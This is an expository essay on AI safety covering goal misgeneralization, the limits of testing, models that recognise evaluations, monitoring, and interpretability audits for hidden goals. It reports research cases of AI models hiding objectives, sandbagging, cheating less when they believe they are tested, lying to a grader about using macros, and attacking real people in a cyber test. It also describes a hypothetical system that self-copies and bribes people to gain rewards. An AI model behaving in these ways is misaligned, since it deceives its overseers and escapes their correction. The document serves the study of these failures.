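If superintelligence is completely unpredictable, there is also no reason to believe reassuring predictions about it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention Mark Waser, who argued that intelligent systems would have to become ethical because cooperation is useful for so many goals, and Frank Tipler, who thought that powerful agents would leave humanity alone because resources are so abundant.

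In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent cooperates only while cooperation gets it more resources than force would. Suppose the agent could get 10 units of resources by trading with people, but only 4 by robbing them, because they would fight back. If it gives no weight to their welfare, it trades. If a new technology then raises the gain from robbery to 15, the agent robs them. An observer who had only seen it trade might have predicted that it would keep trading.

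### Yampolskiy's argument

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, presents a proof that people can't precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a superintelligent system, even if they know its final goals:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict the system's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. So that person would be as intelligent as the system.
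4. But a superintelligent system is, by definition, more intelligent than any person.
5. So nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

This is Vinge's argument applied to every subject at once, and it has similar limits. Someone could make the same decisions as the system without being as intelligent by copying them from a second computer running the same system.

Even without such help, the proof shows only that a person can't predict every decision. They might still predict 99 decisions out of 100, or all the decisions of a particular kind. For example, if a superintelligent chess player is trying to win and only one move gives checkmate, a beginner can predict that move.

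Yampolskiy accepts much of this. He says statistical predictions can be better than random guesses, and that people can usually predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the steps in between. He also says all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals. So his argument doesn't support critics who think nobody can predict whether a superintelligent system would seek resources.

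He nevertheless concludes that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". This conclusion needs the further premise that people can't be sure a system is safe unless they can predict its specific actions. He supports this premise mainly by arguing that there are infinitely many ways to reach any desirable result, and that most of them are unsafe or have bad side effects. He also argues separately from limits on what any general method can determine about computer programs.

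A prediction that a system will achieve its goal may not cover how it will do so, which is a good reason not to rely on that prediction. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention an AI system told to cure cancer that might kidnap people to experiment on. Someone could correctly predict that the system will find a cure without predicting the kidnapping.

But some limits apply to every possible plan. If a system can act only through a crane that can't lift more than two tonnes, people don't need to predict each lift to know that it won't lift three. Finding such a limit is much harder for a system that can write software and persuade people, but Yampolskiy's proof doesn't show that it's impossible.

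### Which predictions would be reassuring

According to Arbital, Vinge's principle implies that anyone who approves the design of a more intelligent system has to do so without knowing exactly what information it will receive or what it will do, so they need some other basis for approving it.

Suppose developers can predict 95 per cent of one system's actions but know nothing about the other 5 per cent. They can't predict any of a second system's actions, but have good reason to believe that its chance of causing serious harm is below one in a million per year. The second system is safer to use, although it is much less predictable in the everyday sense.

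The quantilizer that picks from the top tenth of a human trader's plans offers a limited version of this. Nobody can predict which plan it will choose, but if its list of the trader's plans is accurate, people know before they switch it on that the expected damage from one choice is at most ten times the trader's. That limit would provide little safety if the trader's own plans were very dangerous.

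To remove the concern, a prediction would have to set a justified upper limit on the probability of harmful outcomes before anyone deploys the system. That limit would have to cover side effects as well as the intended result, be low enough given the severity of the possible harm, and still hold when the system gains new options, as the trading agent did when robbery became profitable. Good test results can justify such a limit only if they reliably indicate what will happen in situations the tests didn't cover.

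## Goal misgeneralization and trust in designed behaviour

A trained system can do what its developers intended in every test and then pursue a different goal in a situation the tests left out. In the standard example, an agent was trained on the video game CoinRun, where it earned a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the right end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles as skilfully as it had in training.

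Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained system competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations, even though its training feedback was correct. It happens under a distribution shift, meaning that the situations in which the system is used differ from those in which it was trained or tested.

### Other ways to fail

A wrongly specified reward is a different problem from goal misgeneralization. Thorstad mentions an agent that was rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Something similar can happen with language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often.

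The tomato agent scored well because its reward was specified wrongly, while the coin agent scored badly once the coin had moved because its reward was still correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues, who ran the coin experiment, use this difference to separate the two failures in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

A system may also stop being competent. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both kinds of failure in one agent, which had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they gave it a partner that always took a wrong order, it skilfully avoided every obstacle but kept following the partner, even though it could observe the repeated penalties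 this brought. It did far worse than an agent moving at random.

| Failure | Was the feedback correct? | Does the system stay competent? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecified reward | No | Yes | Bucket over the head |
| Loss of competence | Yes | No | Stuck when its view is upside down |
| Goal misgeneralization | Yes | Yes | Runs past the coin |

Langosco and colleagues measured the last distinction with a formula that Orseau and colleagues devised for telling agents from devices. In a small grid world, the formula gave a 99.99 per cent probability of being an agent to a simulated policy that went to where the goal used to be. It gave a probability of about 7 per cent to another policy, which wandered after its starting point changed.

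Making a system more capable may fix failures of competence but worsen goal misgeneralization. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* considers a planner with one component that predicts the results of its actions and another that judges those results. With better predictions, the planner makes fewer mistakes, but if its judgement is biased, it also becomes more effective at bringing about the wrong results.

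### How correct feedback can teach the wrong goal

In the original CoinRun levels, the goals "reach the coin" and "run to the right" earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't determine which one the network learns. Langosco and colleagues suggest that networks tend to learn a substitute goal when it depends on simpler features than the intended goal, or when it can be achieved more often.

They also name two conditions that goal misgeneralization requires. Training must be varied enough to teach skills that still work in new situations, and some substitute goal must correlate with the intended one during training but diverge from it later. Both conditions are common in real problems. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related general result, that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one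 elsewhere. The result doesn't give a probability for this.

A simple model shows how a small initial leaning can settle the matter. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, treat a network as a mixture of fixed policies. Each policy has a weight, which is the probability that the network follows it. The weights are proportional to e raised to some adjustable number, and training changes each number at this rate:

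Rate of change = weight × (reward of this policy − average reward)

Suppose a network starts with three policies. Two of them always reach the coin in training, and the third never does. By the time the third has almost disappeared, the equations give these weights:

| Policy | Reward in training | Weight at the start | Weight later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to the right | 1 | 30% | 82% |
| Reach the coin | 1 | 20% | 17% |
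| Wander about | 0 | 50% | 1% |

The first two policies earned the same reward, yet a lead of 3 to 2 grew to nearly 5 to 1. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, in general, policies in their model that earn less than the best fade away, and among equally good ones, those that start ahead pull further ahead. Training a real network also changes the policies themselves, so the model only illustrates how training could amplify an initial leaning.

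### The first experiments

A program generated a new layout for each CoinRun level, so the agent couldn't memorise a route. But the coin's position never changed, and varying everything else didn't teach the agent to seek it. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it in the test, even though always running right would still have earned nearly all the available reward in training.

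A little variety wasn't enough in another game, where a mouse had to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the mouse learned to go to the corner. The researchers then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, so going to the corner no longer worked perfectly. The mouse still relied on location until the region was quite large.

In a third game, the intended goal was unclear. An agent learned to find a yellow line, but its training didn't establish whether colour or shape mattered. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time.

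Even the coin agent's wrong goal was hard to identify. The agent had an actor that chose moves and a critic that predicted reward. The critic gave the highest value to touching the wall at the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin. But when the researchers made that wall passable, the actor went straight through it in all 114 trials where it reached the wall. The actor's behaviour fitted a goal of running right rather than the critic's goal of reaching the wall, though both goals had fitted the training levels perfectly.

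The keys-and-chests experiment is the most relevant to instrumental convergence. An agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. The test had twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. It had apparently learned to value keys for their own sake and not just as a means of opening chests.

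Shah and colleagues found that a system can cause a distribution shift by succeeding. In one game, an agent collected apples while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields that destroyed a monster on contact. It trained on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present. In games of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters early on, then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on games of 100 steps didn't make this mistake.

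In another game, an agent earned rewards for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. At first it was so bad at chopping that any improvement increased its reward. Then it became good enough to clear the forest, and went through a long period of almost no reward before it learned to leave some trees standing.

They also tested Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, by prompting it with ten example conversations about evaluating expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, so evaluating it required asking for their values. When the expression was 6 + 2, Gopher output the question "What's 6?" before giving the answer.

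Shah and colleagues admit that they built many of their examples to demonstrate the problem. Their experiments therefore show that goal misgeneralization can happen but provide little evidence of how often it does.

### Narrow lessons with broad effects

With language models, it can be hard to tell whether the training feedback was correct. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, which gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It might have learned to be informative whatever the question. But the people who rated its answers in training had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such advice.

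Barzdukas and colleagues avoided the difficulty by building a misgeneralizing model on purpose. They taught a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answered correctly when the question was labelled A and refused when it was labelled B. "Bob" did the reverse. The questions were the same under both labels, and the model answered as each character about half the time.

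The researchers then rewarded the model for correct answers to questions with label A. Its accuracy on these rose from 40 to 63 per cent, while its accuracy on the identical questions with label B fell from 40 per cent to zero. The model had learned to behave like Alice, and hadn't lost the ability to answer the questions. The researchers point out that natural failures may look quite different from this artificial one.

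Emergent misalignment is a less contrived effect, in which training a language model on a narrow task makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes its discovery by Betley and colleagues in 2025. They trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. It gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6 per cent of the time on a broader set of 48 fixed in advance. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared.

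This isn't quite goal misgeneralization, since the training examples were themselves bad, but they were ambiguous in the same way. They fitted both "write insecure code" and "be the sort of author who harms people". The security course made the second reading less likely without changing any of the code.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* provides causal evidence for this explanation. It identified a small set of directions in a model's activations that represented the character of such an author and existed before the narrow training. Removing these directions from the activations throughout training cut broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to a model that had not had the narrow training produced misalignment in up to 45.4 per cent of answers.

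*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that two models with the same overall rate of misbehaviour may misbehave in entirely different ways. Its benchmark therefore scores eight kinds of misbehaviour separately and compares each model with one that had similar but harmless training. Overall rates like these don't distinguish a model that praises dictators from one that tries to avoid shutdown, though the second matters more to the question of convergence.

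### Predicting and reducing misgeneralization

Ambiguous feedback would be much less of a problem if developers could predict which goal a training process will teach. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find objects of a certain colour and shape in small mazes. Some agents trained on only one object, while others then trained on a second. They tested each agent in mazes containing pairs of objects, 276 pairs in all, and recorded which object it went to first.

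The agents chose consistently enough that giving each object a single score for each agent predicted which of two objects the agent would choose more often in about 90 per cent of pairs left out of the scoring. Agents trained on one object and then another kept some of their preferences from the first, and reversing the order could change the result a lot. Brown and Young report that their simple model of how preferences grow during training predicts behaviour accurately, even for kinds of training it wasn't fitted to.

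Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour did, whereas colour had more influence in the experiment with the yellow gem. Both teams used image-processing networks in simple mazes, yet the preferences differed, so a preference found in one set-up does not reliably predict the preference in another.

Language models also show early signs of predictability. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on test questions before narrow training could predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards.

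The simplest way to reduce misgeneralization is to train on situations where the intended goal and its substitutes lead to different actions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a way to find such situations automatically, by concentrating training on levels where the agent gets much less reward than it could have. In the keys and chests environment, a level with 3 keys and 10 chests hardly distinguishes an agent that pursues keys from one that pursues chests. A level with 10 keys and 3 chests usually does, because the key-pursuing agent loses time on long detours. The method can only select levels that the level generator can produce.

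Shah and colleagues suggest training several networks and asking a person whenever they disagree. If one had learned to seek the coin and another to run right, moving the coin would make them disagree. But Langosco and colleagues got the same wrong goal each time they repeated the training from a different random start, so the networks might all agree and nobody would be asked.

Attempts to repair models after training have partly succeeded. According to *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. Pushing the model's activations towards honesty reduced this to 24.2 per cent with one method and 20.8 per cent with another.

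### What a clean test record is worth

Suppose a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a single failure. If its true failure rate on such tests were 0.1 per cent, it would have had only about a 5 per cent chance of doing so:

(1 − 0.001)^3,000 ≈ 0.05

Developers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. This would be a good result for many products, but a system handling a million requests a day could still fail up to 1,000 times a day. To lower that limit to one in a million, they would need about 3 million tests.

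This limit applies to situations drawn in the same way as the tests. The failure rate in use depends on how common each situation is there:

Failure rate in use = sum over all situations of (share of use × chance of failure in that situation)

If no situation is more than 100 times as common in use as in testing, each term in this sum is at most 100 times what it was in the tests, and the limit rises to 100 × 0.1 = 10 per cent. Rare situations can easily become 100 times as common. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical scheduling assistant that learned to book restaurants before the COVID-19 pandemic.

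A perfect test record puts no limit on how often a system fails in situations that never came up in testing. It could fail in every one of them, whether they make up 5 per cent of its use or most of it. The CoinRun agent would have done very well on 3,000 more levels with the coin at the end, but that result would not have shown how it behaves when the coin is elsewhere.

The calculation also requires the tests to be independent, and slight variations on ten scenarios aren't. Nor does it hold if developers retrain a system on the tests it failed and then repeat those tests, because they have now trained it to pass them.

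People can sometimes restore the limit with knowledge that doesn't come from the tests. If an engineer knows that a lift's controller responds only to its load and its floor, and has tested every combination, the tests cover every situation the controller can meet. A language-model agent responds to any text anyone sends it, so nobody can list all the situations it might meet.

### Models that recognise tests

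If a model can detect that it is being tested, it can behave one way in tests and another way in use, just as the model that had learned to be Alice behaved differently with labels A and B.

The UK's AI Security Institute published evidence on this in December 2026. In 96 per cent of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

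The 96 per cent figure weakens the argument from testing. It isn't a rate of deception, since a model can consider that it might be in a test and then behave just as it would otherwise. But if 3,000 runs went perfectly and developers trusted only the 4 per cent in which the model hadn't raised that possibility, they would have 120 runs, and the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate would rise from 0.1 to about 2.5 per cent. Even that limit would be too optimistic if the model had recognised some of those 120 tests without writing it down.

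Other evidence suggests that recognising a test does sometimes change a model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses what Anthropic found when it used interpretability tools to study its audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of transcripts, the tools linked the model's awareness of a test to a particular choice it made. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36 per cent. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

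*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment with a task that tempted models to cheat. Adding a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 per cent of runs, a large effect in the expected direction. The same line reduced the previous version's cheating only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one task.

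Models can also mistake a real situation for a simulated one. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the cybersecurity test in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. A model that behaves worse when it thinks nothing is real could therefore do harm outside a test.

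Developers can respond by monitoring systems in use, which doesn't depend on tests resembling real use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which one AI system reviews another's actions and written reasoning to stop that system before it does harm. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

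### From a wrong goal to convergent means

Goal misgeneralization gives the case for instrumental convergence something it otherwise lacks, which is an account of how a system could get a harmful goal when nobody gave it one. The combined argument is:

1. Training feedback fits several goals, so a system may learn one that its developers didn't intend.
2. If its abilities carry over to new situations, it will pursue that goal competently there.
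3. Staying in operation and gaining resources help with a wide range of goals, including wrong ones.
4. So the system has reason to pursue these means if it also meets the other conditions for convergence.
5. It has an extra reason to resist correction, since people who discovered the wrong goal would want to change it.

The argument depends heavily on the fourth step. The CoinRun agent has a wrong goal but no reason to protect itself, because it doesn't know that it runs on a computer. The agent that collects too many keys isn't an example of instrumental convergence either, although it looks more like Omohundro's resource gatherer. An agent that wanted keys only as a means would have stopped collecting them once they were useless. The keys example also suggests another way that resource gathering could arise. A system that often needs money or computing power in training might come to want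 them for their own sake, and would then keep gathering them even when they served no other goal.

Shah and colleagues imagine a system that does meet the conditions. A company trains it to write computer code and rewards it when programmers approve the code by clicking "merge". The system learns to pursue the clicks themselves. For a long time, the best way to get them is to write good code. Once it learns enough about the world to find another way, it copies itself to other machines, steals billions of dollars and bribes people to click. Shah and colleagues call the details of the story implausible, but say they know of no concrete technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

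The wrong goal in this story is ordinary. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which examines the incentive to get around human override, makes the same point about goals in general. The developers' intended objective doesn't have to be exotic for whatever objective the system actually acquired to give it this incentive.

### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad accepts that goals can misgeneralize to some degree, but doubts that they will do so badly enough to support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He argues that as systems become more capable and train on a wider range of situations, the range and likelihood of their mistakes shrink, much as they do in people. A simple game-playing agent may hoard keys, but a language model trained on text about nearly every subject can explain why hoarding them would be a mistake. When he put the idea to GPT-4o, its answer was that hoarding them would be inefficient. He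 adds that no known example of misgeneralization is nearly as severe as the argument for catastrophe requires, and that many of the examples involve very simple systems.

The early experiments partly support him. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of levels made a large difference, and training on longer games stopped the agent from collecting shields it didn't need. Gopher's redundant question about the number 6 was harmless, and no current model would ask it.

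One reply is that varied training helps only if it separates the intended goal from the substitutes. CoinRun's levels varied in almost everything except the coin's position, which was the feature that mattered. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay fixed throughout any training, such as the absence of a major world war. The absence of a real opportunity to take a great deal of power unnoticed may be another. Developers can simulate such an opportunity, but a model that recognises the simulation learns only how to behave in simulations.

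Another reply is that a system can correctly predict what people want without pursuing it. In the scheduling example, the assistant can tell that Alice would prefer a video call during the pandemic, but it books a restaurant and misleads her about the risk. GPT-4o's answer shows that it understood the game, but not what it would do as an agent. Järviniemi and colleagues found this gap in practice, as Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

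That incident also makes it harder to call the known cases mild. Mythos 5's task was to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. It took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It isn't clear that this was goal misgeneralization, since that depends on whether training had ever rewarded similar shortcuts. But Mythos 5 was one of the most broadly trained systems in existence, and it pursued a narrow task to the detriment of strangers.

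Emergent misalignment is weaker evidence against Thorstad. A model trained on a very wide range of text can still generalize broadly from a few thousand examples. But those examples were bad, so they don't show what good feedback would do.

None of these cases involves a system trying to gain lasting control over people, and Thorstad is right that nobody can simply extrapolate from a hoard of keys to a catastrophe. But his own forecast is also an extrapolation, because he assumes that broader training will cover the differences that matter, and the people who choose the training data often don't know what those are. Shah and colleagues asked for studies of how often a feature that stays fixed in training leads to misgeneralization when it changes, and how this depends on a system's size. Such studies on capable agents would do more to settle the dispute than further examples on either side.

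### Hand-written systems

A hand-written program can't misgeneralize a goal in this sense, because it doesn't learn its goal from data that several goals could fit. A traditional chess engine that counts nine points for a queen does so in every position, however unusual.

A programmed system can still fail in a similar way if the rule its programmers wrote is only a substitute for what they wanted. A vending machine that identifies coins by size and weight works well until somebody puts in a metal disc of the same size and weight. Strictly, this is a wrong specification, but the machine's owner, like the coin agent's developers, sees a system that passed its tests fail when the situation changes.

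The limits on testing apply equally to both kinds of system, since the calculation doesn't depend on how they were built, but the other evidence available differs. An engineer can read the vending machine's rule, see that it checks only size and weight, and predict the problem with metal discs before anyone tries one. Programs that mix the two approaches allow this only in part. Many modern chess engines combine a hand-written search with a neural network that scores positions, and an engineer can't tell from the search code what the network learned to score highly.

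## What interpretability tools can reveal about a model's goals

A trained network has no written statement of its goals, so researchers look for signs of them in its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. What they find may not be a goal, because a network can represent something without using it, or use it without pursuing it. In the same way, a taxi driver may know where the casino is, and may use it as a landmark, without wanting to go there.

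### How the main tools work

Researchers use a probe to look for something they have chosen in advance, such as deception. They collect a model's activations during honest and dishonest answers, then fit a weight to each activation so that the total is high for dishonest answers and low for honest ones:

Score = (weight 1 × activation 1) + (weight 2 × activation 2) + …

A high score on a new answer means that the activations contain information that correlated with dishonesty in the examples. It doesn't show that the model uses this information. The researchers who found plans in the Sokoban network therefore also edited its activations to test whether it used those plans.

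Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder without choosing a topic first. This small network learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and rewrites a model's activations as a weighted sum of a few of them. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, researchers label the features later, by inspecting them. If a feature is most active on texts about bribery, they might label it "bribery", but the model could be describing, refusing or planning a bribe when the feature is active.

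A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, describes activations in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two further copies of the model they were studying:

1. One copy receives the activations at a particular word and writes a short description of them.
2. The other copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations.
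3. Training rewards the first copy when the reconstruction is close, and teaches the second to reconstruct more accurately.

They score the result by how much of the variation in the activations survives the round trip:

Share explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / total variation)

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where always guessing the average activations scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The training doesn't require the descriptions to be true, and some quote sentences that weren't in the model's input. The researchers found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions for several nearby words.

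Circuit tracing follows how features influence one another and the output. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 used a calculator that researchers had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Some of the English descriptions of its activations referred to deception. But an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an output, suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the problem and had relied on that answer more than on the calculator's.

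Steering means changing a model's activations to see whether its behaviour changes too. Researchers usually record the activations on two contrasting prompts, subtract one set from the other, and add the difference while the model runs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead created the contrast by editing one of their English descriptions. They had asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a rule rewarding even ones. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the resulting difference, it gave odd numbers much more often. The information about the reward was therefore affecting its choice.

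Steering can also create the behaviour that researchers are looking for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found that models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have.

| Tool | Is the information present? | Does it affect behaviour? | Is it a goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Yes, if the probe works on new examples | Not shown | Not shown |
| Sparse autoencoder | Yes, if the label is right | Not shown | Not shown |
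| Natural language autoencoder | Often, but descriptions can be false | Not shown | Not shown |
| Circuit tracing | Yes, if the labels are right | Estimated, for one output | Not shown |
| Steering | Suggested by the effect | Yes | Only if the model adapts to reach the same target in many situations |

The last entry follows from Kenton and colleagues' test for agents, which is whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. Changing one answer about odd numbers doesn't meet that standard, but an experiment on a much simpler network comes closer.

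### The maze-solving network

Langosco and colleagues trained networks to guide a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. For one network, the cheese was always placed within a five-by-five region in the top right corner during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) investigates why.

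The researchers first studied the mouse's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some point. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A simple formula based on three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps needed to reach it. They concluded that the network pursued at least two goals, and that features of the maze influenced which one it followed.

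The researchers then looked at 128 channels about halfway through the network. Each is a 16-by-16 grid of activations that works like a rough map of the maze. They picked out 11 channels by eye in which the high values were where the cheese was. To check that these channels mattered, they replaced the activations in them with values copied from a different maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. So the channels affect the mouse mainly through the position of the cheese, though they must carry a little other information.

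The researchers then edited the map directly. Raising a single activation, out of 32,768, often sent the mouse to the matching spot in the maze while it ignored the real cheese. The mouse was harder to steer to spots far from the route to the top right corner. The researchers measured the effect with a kind of average of the probabilities of the moves leading to each chosen square, which was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the actual cheese worked better, so other parts of the network that Mini and colleagues didn't find must also track it.

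Some of their results remain puzzling. Subtracting a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese, made the mouse less likely to seek cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner drew the mouse there, but subtracting it changed little. They also did not work out how the network weighs the cheese against the corner.

The mouse found its way to the edited location through many different mazes, which is good evidence of an internal target. But the researchers had a big advantage because they could see the cheese on the screen, and the mouse's behaviour had already suggested both goals. Someone examining a language model may not know what to look for.

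### Finding planted goals

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden goal, and other teams try to find that goal without being told what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented research describing 52 biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

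Three of the four teams discovered the goal. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. Access clearly helped, but one model and four teams are too few to tell how much of the success came from looking inside the model and how much from searching its training data.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that AI agents solved the same game in 13 per cent of attempts, and in 42 per cent when the researchers pooled the findings of many agents. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were both key. The interpretability tools may have been partly another way of searching that data, because a sparse autoencoder helped only if its training data included the invented research.

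Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their natural language autoencoder on ordinary text only. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with this tool found the hidden motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts without seeing any training data, compared with less than 3 per cent for agents without it. This is an advance because a goal that arises by accident may leave no evidence in that data. Still, the agents failed in at least 85 per cent of attempts. The researchers also chose which layer to read because earlier work had located the relevant feature there. Autoencoders that read a later layer never mentioned reward models, and an auditor who didn't already know the answer would not have known which layer to choose.

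Sheshadri and colleagues tested more tools on 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, from flattery to a secret preference for Russia's interests. An agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which had a second AI write many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58 per cent. Tools for examining or changing activations helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models easiest to audit, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing.

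Agents sometimes had the right evidence but failed to interpret it. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the input and output of programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

### False alarms

A high success rate is much weaker evidence that a tool works if the tool also flags harmless models. Most of these studies can't measure how often that happens because every model they tested had something to find. In *AuditBench*, an agent could also make ten guesses and needed only one to be right.

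In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained two models to underperform on certain tests. It also trained three harmless models with odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had identified one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. They had relied too much on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. Probes for deception correctly flagged one of the underperforming models, but the odd habits also triggered them.

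The auditors did slightly better when they were allowed to train the models, getting two of the five right. Training on one correct answer restored the full ability of both underperforming models. It sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that identified all three saboteurs and cleared both harmless models, so false alarms aren't inevitable. But these saboteurs hadn't been trained to hide what they did, and the auditor caught them by reading transcripts rather than activations.

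Even a low rate of false alarms matters when harmful goals are rare. Suppose that 10 models in 1,000 have such a goal, and that a tool catches 6 of them but also flags 5 per cent of the other 990, which is about 50 models:

Share of flagged models with a harmful goal = 6 / (6 + 50) ≈ 11 per cent

An alarm from this tool would be a good reason to investigate a model, but weak evidence that it has a harmful goal.

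### Goals that nobody planted

AI companies already use internal evidence when they assess their models. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview had been told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. The natural language autoencoder described this line as a trick to mislead whoever was grading the work, though nothing in the model's output mentioned a grader. Anthropic's June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5 reports that internal analysis indicated the model was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive. Such evidence can help investigators tell whether a model broke a rule knowingly or by mistake. But it concerns the model's motive in a single episode, and that motive may not persist.

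The tools have done worse when researchers could check their answers on ordinary behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected oddities that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma misread a short piece of code containing the names "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed these to "a" and "b". The researchers then gave an AI predictor the original conversation and asked whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Access to a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or a third tool that answers questions about activations did not improve its predictions.

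The outputs nearly always mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but those from the natural language autoencoder stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that made a difference.

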